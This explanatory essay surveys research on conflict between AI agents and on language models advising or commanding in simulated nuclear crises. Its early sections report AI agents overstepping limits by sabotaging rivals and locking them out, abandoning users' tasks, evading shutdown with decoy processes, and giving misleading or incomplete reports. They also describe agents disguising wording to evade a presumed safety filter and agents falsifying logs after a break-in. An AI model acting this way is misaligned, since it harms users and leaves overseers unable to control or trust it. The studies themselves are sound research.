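In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents proposed and ran a tournament to compare how well the program performed in each language, and agreed that the winner would keep control of the program. In the case Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected Rust to win. In its reasoning, it described the proposal as self-serving but "genuinely principled", and noted that it should avoid seeming to search for a measure that favoured Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents later conceded and gave up the tasks their users had set.

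This was clearly a good deal for the Rust agent, but it is harder to say why the others agreed. Suppose the Go agent had a one-in-three chance of winning a fight but only a one-in-ten chance of winning a test of speed. The tournament would be the better option only if its user's losses from fighting exceeded about 23% of the migration's value. The Go agent may have judged that the losses would be at least that large, or it may have accepted because the method looked impartial, without estimating its chances.

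An agent of the second kind is easy to exploit, because whoever proposes the measure can choose one it expects to win on. The measure may also miss what the users care about. A company might want its backend in TypeScript because its staff already know the language, and a speed test wouldn't measure that.

Perhaps more surprisingly, the losers kept their word after the tournament, although they still had administrator rights and could presumably have gone back to fighting. They had solved a commitment problem without an outside enforcer. However, they were copies of one model, so each may have found it easy to predict what the others would do.

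Anthropic doesn't report what each agent told its own user at the end of an episode, or whether the losers of a tournament plainly admitted that they had abandoned their task. It does describe the apologies, explanations and requests for help that agents left in shared files beside the code, but these help only if somebody reads them, and no human took part in the episodes.

A user couldn't safely assume that such a report would be complete. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as about as honest as its other recent models, but Anthropic's examples of the model's shortcomings include some misleading reports. In one, Claude called a production release healthy without checking it sufficiently. In another, it tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. After a truce, two of the three users might have no migration and not know why.

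### How far the results carry over

The researchers created the conflict by giving the agents incompatible tasks, and made lockouts possible by giving them administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that these conditions rarely occur together in normal use, which makes the experiment closer to a stress test. The experiment can show how a conflict develops, but not how often one begins. Anthropic doesn't describe the real case that inspired it. The commentary also notes that Anthropic published a blog post without a formal paper, appendix or code, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

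These are good reasons not to use the 98% figure as a forecast for deployed systems. They do less to weaken the finding about sabotage, because nobody told the agents to attack anyone, and the agents could have stopped at the start to ask for help, as many eventually did.

Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. Fowler recommends limiting each agent to the permissions its task requires, having a human approve sensitive actions, keeping logs and providing a way to switch agents off. Security companies stand to gain from such advice, but the experiment supports at least part of it, since an agent without administrator rights could not have disabled its rivals' accounts.

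Narrower rights wouldn't remove the conflict. If all three agents could still replace the program on the fourth machine, they could keep overwriting one another until time ran out. Fewer episodes might then end by force, but more might never settle. A human who answered questions could help more, because one reply about which language to use would remove the reason to fight. Anthropic doesn't report episodes with either change, so the size of these effects is a guess.

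Another limit is that the three agents in each episode were copies of the same model. A truce requires all three to agree, so a single holdout can prevent it. If an Opus 4.6 agent shared the machine with two Mythos 5 agents, the result might be much closer to Opus 4.6's usual record than to 98%. The Mythos 5 agents might instead persuade it to agree, or lock it out. Anthropic acknowledges that agents that meet in the real world probably won't all be Claude models.

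*The Troy Moment* (2026), published in September, does include teams of different models. It gave agents impossible tasks, in which a correct repair to a program still conflicted with a test they were not supposed to change. Agents typically rechecked a peer's claims before acting on them, and in the mixed teams different models contributed different things, such as diagnosing the problem and setting group norms. The rechecking is mildly encouraging for truces between different models, because an agent is more likely to believe an explanation it can check. But those agents were teammates, and it is unclear whether rivals would check each other's claims as carefully.

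Anthropic also has a newer model now, Mythos 5.2, which thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Results varied so much between earlier models that the August figures may not apply to it.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation expects that as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, smaller mistakes in their instructions could cause conflict, even in settings where everyone meant them to cooperate. The obvious remedy is to make agents quicker to give up a task for the sake of peace, but such agents might also go along with peers that are doing harm. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

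An agent that will drop its own task for one that a group prefers is easier to make peace with, but also easier to draw into collusion. The losers of the tournament dropped their tasks, which looks like good conduct because it ended a damaging fight, but the same readiness to defer could do harm in a group with a worse plan. Anderson adds that training agents to resist pressure from others might tie them more closely to their current goals and make them less willing to accept correction.

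### Conflict over shared resources

Agents can also come into conflict when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic reports one case from its work with Mythos 5 in which a fault in the set-up sometimes placed agents that were solving mathematics problems in the same working directory. They had to share files, tools and a request limit. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by running decoy processes.

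Some of the agents also misjudged the cause of the trouble. Whereas the agents in the migration experiment correctly noticed rivals but misread their motives, these agents assumed that an automatic safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of certain words, so they disguised their vocabulary. Nobody had designed this conflict, which weakens the objection that such fights need deliberately incompatible instructions. But it was the only instance Anthropic had seen, and it happened in a faulty set-up.

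The overloading of the job queue described in the first section involved no hostility and didn't require the agents to think about one another at all. In the run that Anthropic describes, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one for every 20,500. An agent making 30 requests a second would need about 22 hours to reach that total, and ten such agents would need a little over two.

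It is hard to say how much harm the flood did, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system would have accepted from agents that took turns. If the system had room for only 117 jobs in any case, the agents wasted many requests but lost no work. If the requests themselves used up bandwidth, they may also have crowded out jobs the system could otherwise have run.

The similarity that Anthropic blames for the flood also appeared in another experiment, where 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Similarity could in principle help. If the two agents in the server example always chose alike, they could only both hold back or both flood, and both holding back would save each company an hour. But copies that easily choose alike may still choose badly. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, they all settled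 on the same strategy and all defected at the same time.

Overuse can also do damage that builds up over time, as in the shared lake that Piatti and colleagues had language models manage. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Starting from a full lake, five boats can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15 tonnes instead, 25 tonnes remain and grow to 50, and fishing at the same rate empties the lake the next month. The boats have then caught 125 tonnes in total and will never catch any more, while at 10 tonnes each they would have caught 150 tonnes by the end of the third month.

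The job queue shows that agents built on 2026 models can still overuse a shared system when they have no agreed way to take turns. It is not a repeat of the lake test, because Anthropic doesn't report that overuse reduced the system's future capacity.

Newer models can effectively avoid such conflicts by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but they completed few of them, and many conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

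Agents can avoid conflict by keeping apart when they can divide the resource, such as the files of a large program. When they share a single live backend or a crowded queue, they need a rule for who goes first. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

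## Escalation when AI systems advise or act for rival states

The agents that fought over the Python program mistook ordinary interference for sabotage. States can misread each other's troops and missiles in the same way, and they now have AI systems to help interpret a rival's actions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that armed forces already use such systems for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. The danger in a crisis is escalation, in which each side answers the other's move with a more harmful one. An AI system can add to escalation through how it interprets a move, what response it recommends and how little time it leaves people to reconsider.

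### Two advisers and a military exercise

Suppose state A holds a military exercise near its border with B, and each state has an AI adviser that tries to minimise its own side's expected losses. A state loses 5 units by mobilising. It loses 50 if it is attacked while unprepared, and mobilising prevents that loss. An adviser should therefore recommend mobilising whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 10%.

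B's adviser estimates a 12% chance that the exercise is cover for an attack, so B mobilises. A's adviser had estimated a 5% chance that B was planning an attack. It assumes that a state planning to attack would certainly mobilise, and that a peaceful state would do so 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, its estimate rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.38), or about 12%, and A mobilises too. Neither state intended to attack, and both advisers calculated correctly. But A's adviser used the 40% figure without accounting for how the exercise looked to B. If it had used 50%, its estimate would have stayed just below 10%.

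Speed makes it harder to correct a mistake such as reading a rival's military exercise as preparation for an attack. If officials take three hours over each recommendation, four moves take twelve hours, and in that time the exercise may end or a diplomat may telephone. If the AI systems answer each other within a minute, the same four moves take at most four minutes. Either state could slow down by itself, but it would then risk responding too late if the other really was about to attack.

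An AI system that acts by itself will carry out its mistaken decisions, whereas officials can reject mistaken advice. Suppose a system wrongly favours a strike in one crisis out of 50. If it only advises, and officials reject nine out of ten of these recommendations, the error leads to a strike in one crisis out of 500. Officials with three minutes to decide and no other source of information may reject far fewer. An adviser can also influence a decision by supplying the assessments and options that officials consider. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives this influence as a reason to test language models on nuclear questions even though humans keep the final say.

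A government may have a reason to give up some human control over whether its nuclear threats are carried out. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce that control. A driver in a game of Chicken gains the same advantage by throwing out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see that he is no longer able to swerve.

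### Language models in command

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five language models by having each one play eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

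Payne's study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, one with the better nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Both sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different.

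The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. A limited nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat against major cities scored 850. The table shows how often each model reached or passed three of the thresholds.

| Model | 450 (tactical nuclear use) | 850 (strategic nuclear threat) | 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
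|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached 450 on the scale. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. The scale places a threat against cities above an actual tactical strike, so a model that made the threat without first launching a strike would count as passing 450. One Claude player chose that threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

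No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent retreat. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with a visible response, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

The models behaved very differently in the same scenario. In one about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game of the same scenario. In a different scenario, two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Both sides' threats were credible, but this led each to act more boldly.

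GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the scenario. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, which made them easier to surprise. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. An observer who had studied only the earlier games would also have made the wrong prediction.

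That game ended in all-out nuclear war, which GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen. Payne had included a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. The chance was between 5% and 15% each time, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. At 10% per move, at least one accident is 88% likely over 20 nuclear-level moves, and accidents occurred in 86% of games. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini chose its only one deliberately. Before the other accidental war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. Any accident at that step would lead to all-out war, so a player that chose it accepted at least a 5% risk of that outcome.

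### Language models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues tested models as advisers rather than commanders. They gave eight models from American and Chinese developers 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about a crisis or conflict. In those 76, the model chose between recommending no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts, and they put each one to every model five times, with the options in random order.

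No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its responses to the crisis scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest rate of recommending no escalation (58%) but also the highest rate of recommending nuclear use (1.9%).

The results look far milder than Payne's, but some of the difference comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two sides combined. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include nuclear use. A recommendation that is rare in any one decision can therefore become likely over a whole crisis. The rest of the gap to Payne's 95% probably reflects both the way opponents provoke each other and the rules of the game.

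The advice also varied between runs. All five answers to a crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once. Letting officials refuse advice is then less of a safeguard, because an official who favours the threat can keep asking until the model recommends it.

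Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and about 10% of those to the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect, increasing the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, since some may reflect real doctrine. In a sample of responses they examined, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

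### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a two-move war game between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state a team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models failed to reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences. This could matter in a crisis, where one dissenting adviser may stop a bad decision.

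The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues had no human players. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but players of a game don't face the consequences that real leaders do. People given the same fictional crisis might also have used nuclear weapons more readily than governments have.

None of these studies had people make decisions after consulting a model, so they can't show how often officials would refuse bad advice. Researchers could give the same crisis to two randomly chosen groups of officials, one with an AI adviser and one without, and vary how much time they have. Jensen and colleagues list interaction between people and models as a subject for future research.

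### What a simulation can show

The rules of Payne's game reward escalation. On each turn, territory moves towards the side that chose the more extreme action, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that makes a concession loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much, and civilian deaths don't affect the score. Threats against cities count for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until one side has passed the tactical threshold, which gives players a reason to cross it.

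Some of the prompts also pushed the models towards action. In the first-strike scenario, each leader was told that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. Two of the three instances of all-out war occurred in this scenario. A model that believed the briefing and attacked was arguably following its instructions, so the result is weak evidence that the models are generally inclined towards nuclear war.

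The prompts also complicate the finding about deadlines. Scenarios with a deadline included the first-strike crisis and one in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime, so they differed in stakes as well as timing. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate these effects. The sample is also small. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference to its chances, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time.

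The models may also have repeated ideas from their training data, which includes a large Cold War literature that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne modelled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union. He replies that the models behaved very differently under identical briefings, and that each kept its style when it changed sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but weaker support for the overall rate of nuclear use, because all three could have drawn on the same literature.

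A model may choose more boldly in a war game it identifies as fictional than in a real crisis. It may also show more restraint if the scenario looks like a safety test. Changing one detail at a time, as Jensen and colleagues did with the country, helps show which details affect a model's choices, but the model may still choose differently in a real crisis.

A fixed list of options can also hide a model's willingness to compromise. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Most of the concessions in Payne's game were unilateral, such as withdrawing troops behind the border. A model that refused all of them might still have agreed to withdraw if its opponent did the same.

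### Could AI make a crisis safer?

A good adviser could prevent some mistakes that people make under pressure. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks when there is no attack. If an attack is under way in one check out of 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real is only about 1%. A frightened official could easily take the alarm as near proof, and an adviser that gave the correct figure might prevent a disaster.

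A second alarm from an independent system with the same error rates would raise the chance to about 50%. But two systems that rely on the same satellite images or the same underlying model may make the same mistake, so the second alarm may add very little evidence. An adviser that wrongly treated them as independent would mistake a 1% risk of war for a 50% risk.

Payne's games offer some evidence that models can read opponents well. Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves missed by 85 points on average, on a scale that runs to 1,000, and showed little bias towards predicting too much or too little aggression. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression and Gemini to overestimate it. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and chose to de-escalate. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then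 launched an expanded nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would look weak. Reading an opponent more accurately helps to keep the peace only if the system, or the person it advises, gives enough weight to avoiding war.

### What governments have agreed

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States and China said so jointly in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru, as Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

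These promises concern the final decision, which a human could keep while AI systems supplied the warning, the assessment and the list of options. In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the wider command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Four of those six had promised human control over the use of the weapons, so they apparently wanted to keep more freedom over the systems that lead up to that decision.

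There was little further progress in late 2026. Pravda.Ru, in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, relayed a newspaper report that the three powers were seeking an agreement on such control around the November summit in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and other coverage doesn't confirm that they reached one. The three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, The Straits Times reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

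Governments have agreed on even less about conventional weapons that select and strike targets by themselves. About 100 countries supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. United Nations talks ended in November 2026 with a pledge to hold further discussions within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Activists say armed forces have already used drones of this kind in a few conflicts.

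The United States and China have also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, together with a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He expected the meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

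Such a channel could give officials time and information that they would not have in an exchange between automated systems. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one. But a state that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident, so a government reporting a real one would need evidence, such as an agent's logs.

A government would also need to find out about the incident quickly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide this by falsifying logs. If agents did the same during an incident between states,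 their own government might be unable to tell quickly what had happened, let alone prove it to a rival.

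## How human principals shape the conflict through their instructions

Much of human principals' influence comes from choosing their AI systems' goals before any conflict begins. A company does this when it sends an agent into a negotiation, and a government does it even when its officials make the final decisions. These choices can also cause a conflict, because an owner can sometimes earn more money by using an agent that is more aggressive than the owner is.

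### Why an owner may want an aggressive agent

The economist John Vickers analysed this incentive in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed the analysis in 1987. They wrote about owners who hire managers, but an owner who instructs an AI agent is in much the same position.

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product. Each firm's agent decides how many units to make. Each unit costs 40 to make, and the market price is 100 minus the two firms' total output. A neutral agent maximises its owner's profit, given the rival's output. Two neutral agents make 20 units each, so the price is 60 and each owner earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

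Now A's owner tells its agent to act as if a unit cost only 25. The agent makes 30 units, B's neutral agent cuts back to 15, and the price falls to 55. A's owner earns 15 × 30 = 450, and B's earns 15 × 15 = 225. Making 30 units pays only because B's agent cuts back, and would be a mistake if B's agent kept making 20.

A's owner can get this effect without lying, for example by telling the agent to maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If profit counts for 70% and revenue for 30%, the agent takes only 70% of its costs into account, so it treats each unit as costing 28.

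B's owner can do the same. The table shows what the owners earn when each agent acts on a unit cost of either 40 or 28, with the earnings of A's owner listed first.

| | B's agent acts on 40 | B's agent acts on 28 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent acts on 40** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **A's agent acts on 28** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Each does better with the aggressive agent whatever the other does, but both end up with 288 instead of 400. The result would be the same if the owners could have their agents act on any cost they chose. If B's agent acts on a cost of *x*, A's owner does best when its own agent makes 10 + *x*/2 units, which is 24 when *x* is 28. Two agents that both act on 28 make 24 units each, so neither owner would gain by choosing a different cost.

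In the server example, an agent would show restraint only if it gave its rival's losses more than half the weight of its own principal's. The owners here push their agents in the opposite direction. When both firms make 24 units, each agent chooses its output as if it counted every unit of profit its rival lost as a gain of half a unit.

The owners lose, but their customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52. The owners' combined profit would be highest if both agents acted as if their cost were 55. Each owner would then make 15 units and earn 450, but customers would pay 70. An agreement between the owners to use less aggressive agents could therefore be a form of collusion.

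The instruction also has to affect the rival's behaviour. If B's agent doesn't notice the change and keeps making 20 units, A's agent, acting on 25, makes 27.5, and A's owner earns about 344 instead of 400. So an owner who hires an aggressive manager needs the rival to know about it. If the agents learn from experience, it may be enough for the rival's agent to see the results.

### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

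*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use learning agents, such as advertisers who enter their figures on a website and let software bid for them. The agents play the same game many times and try to minimise regret, which is the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout. If one agent keeps flooding the market, a rival agent learns that it earns more by producing less, whatever the reason for the first agent's behaviour.

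A user can gain by misreporting to an agent, even one that is trying to maximise the user's own gains. The agent treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, but the user can foresee that they will adapt. A misreport can make the agent act in a way that would be a mistake if the rivals' behaviour were fixed, but that leads them to respond in a way that benefits the user. In Kolumbus and Nisan's market example, each user gets 1/36 if both are truthful. A user who misreports alone gets 1/32, and each gets 1/50 if both misreport as well as they can. These payoffs match the 400, 450 and 288 in the earlier example, on a different scale.

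They prove that in two-firm markets of this kind, misreporting never reduces total output and usually raises it. If both firms stay in business, neither gains overall. A firm with much lower costs than its rival may gain, because it can report costs so low that its agent drives the rival out. Both users are willing to report truthfully only if one firm would have made nothing anyway, or if both firms have zero costs and so cannot report lower ones.

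Misreporting can also help both users. In one of the games, the first user has an action that is better whatever the second user's agent does, but that agent's best response to it is one the first user dislikes. If the first user misreports, their own agent plays the other action most of the time, and the second user's agent responds in a way that is better for both users. The first user's payoff rises from 2 to almost 3.

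In a third kind of game, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In one example, the first user gets 1/5 by telling the truth and 1/3 by misreporting alone. When both users misreport as well as they can, each gets the same as if both had been honest. Whether people make a conflict worse by manipulating their own agents therefore depends on the game the agents are playing.

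The proofs concern agents that never punish, reward or reason about one another. Agents built on language models can do all three, which could make an aggressive instruction less profitable. Suppose A's agent makes 27.5 units under such an instruction. B's agent would maximise its owner's profit by making 16.25. Making 20 instead would reduce B's owner's profit by about 14 and A's owner's by about 103, which might be worthwhile for B's owner if it persuades A's owner to change the instruction.

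Misreporting has another drawback. An agent that believes a unit costs 28 will accept an outside order at 30, and its owner will lose 10 on every unit. The agent will also overstate its profit. When both agents act on a cost of 28, each will report 576, twice what its owner has earned.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

A principal who gets a bad result may want to know whether their own agent failed or the agents failed to work together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* separates these problems by describing each situation as two games with the same moves, one with the agents' payoffs and the other with the principals'.

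In the paper's example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but it loses 3 if both take the motorway and 2 if both take the beach road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If they took turns on the beach road, each would average 4.

Control fails if a car takes the motorway when its passenger wanted the view, or if it can't work out which route is best. Cooperation fails if both cars want the motorway to themselves, or if they can't communicate well enough to take turns. So each kind of failure can come from alignment (what the agents want) or capability (what they can manage). The paper measures each on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores in the last column are for the two agents that flood the shared server.

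| Measure | Meaning of a score of 1 | Server agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has the same preferences as its principal | 1 |
| Individual capability | The agent gives the best response to what the others do | 1 |
| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences | 0.05 |
| Collective capability | The agents achieve as high a total as their individual abilities allow | 0 |

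To measure individual alignment, the paper puts the agent's and the principal's payoffs on a common scale and calculates the distance between them. Opposite preferences score 0. Individual capability depends on how far an agent gets from its worst possible response towards its best. Collective alignment depends on how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total for everyone. The server agents score only 0.05 with the scaling used in the paper's simulations. The two cars score about 0.35, partly because they agree that meeting on the beach road is the worst outcome.

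Collective capability is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total that the agents close. On the server, this gap is one hour per company, and the agents close none of it. If they held back together half the time and flooded it together the other half, they would score 0.5.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best possible:

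loss ≤ misalignment + *r* × (individual errors + missed cooperation) + remainder

Here *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. In the server case, the agents are aligned with their companies and make no errors, so each company's entire loss of one hour comes from missed cooperation. The paper also proves that principals can have perfect control over their agents and still lose almost as much as a game allows.

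The remainder covers cases where the agents give the principals' interests the wrong relative weights. Suppose missing an appointment would be a loss of 4 for agent A's principal and 6 for agent B's, but agent A counts every loss double. Agent A still ranks all outcomes as its principal does, so it is perfectly aligned. But if the two agents cooperate to minimise their total loss, they will give the appointment to A's principal, because they compare 8 with 6. The outcome is on the Pareto frontier, but the principals' total loss is 6 when it could have been 4. Principals who expect agents to cooperate in this way have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

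The paper also reports simulations of random games with about ten possible outcomes. The simulations varied one of the four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9, and the principals' welfare increased with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, although this may be because coordination is easy in small games. Capability can matter a great deal in other games, some of which are so sensitive that even slight departures from the best response can take the agents from the best outcome almost to the worst.

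The model leaves out how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. This matters in the example of the two firms, where an owner that tells its agent to act on a cost of 28 deliberately makes the agent less aligned with the owner's interests, yet earns more than it would with a neutral agent. A low alignment score therefore does not always mean that someone made a mistake.

### What people pass on to their agents

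The owners of the two firms calculated which instructions to give. Most people who write instructions for an AI agent probably don't, so their habits and skills may matter more than their strategy.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a $4,000 bargaining range. Participants wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Their bonus rose with their agents' gains, so everyone had the same goal and personal taste should not have mattered.

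The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Participants' measured traits explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of their instructions explained 63%. These figures presumably overlap, since the traits could affect the agents only through the text. Imas and colleagues call skill at getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency" and suggest that it may become a new source of inequality.

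*Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Imas, reports that people who negotiated for themselves most often split the gains evenly, while the results of agents negotiating for people varied much more. The gap between men's and women's results also reversed when agents did the negotiating. How someone bargains in person may therefore be a poor guide to how their agent will do.

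Much of this variation is only in how the two sides divided the $4,000. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) provides more evidence on negotiations that end without a deal. It reports on an MIT competition in which entrants wrote the agents' prompts and the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmth was associated with more deals and larger gains. Long conversations were associated with dominant agents and tended to end without a deal.

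Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, MIT Sloan reported, although many entrants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. This is a correlation, and people who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better ones. Still, it suggests that an owner has less reason to choose an aggressive agent for haggling than in the market example, because the other side can walk away from a haggle, while B's agent could only cut its output or accept a lower profit.

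Aggressive offers don't always waste value. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then repeated the games with language models and with specially written programs. The programs made selfish offers that the others often rejected, yet they achieved 74% to 80% of the possible joint gains. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% and the better language model 62%. Each player could make three offers, so a rejection was not final, and it gave the programs information about what the others wanted. The language models dated from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

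Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without further human involvement. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two other runs, Anthropic randomly assigned employees either Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

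For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If the model had made no difference to their preferences, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time.

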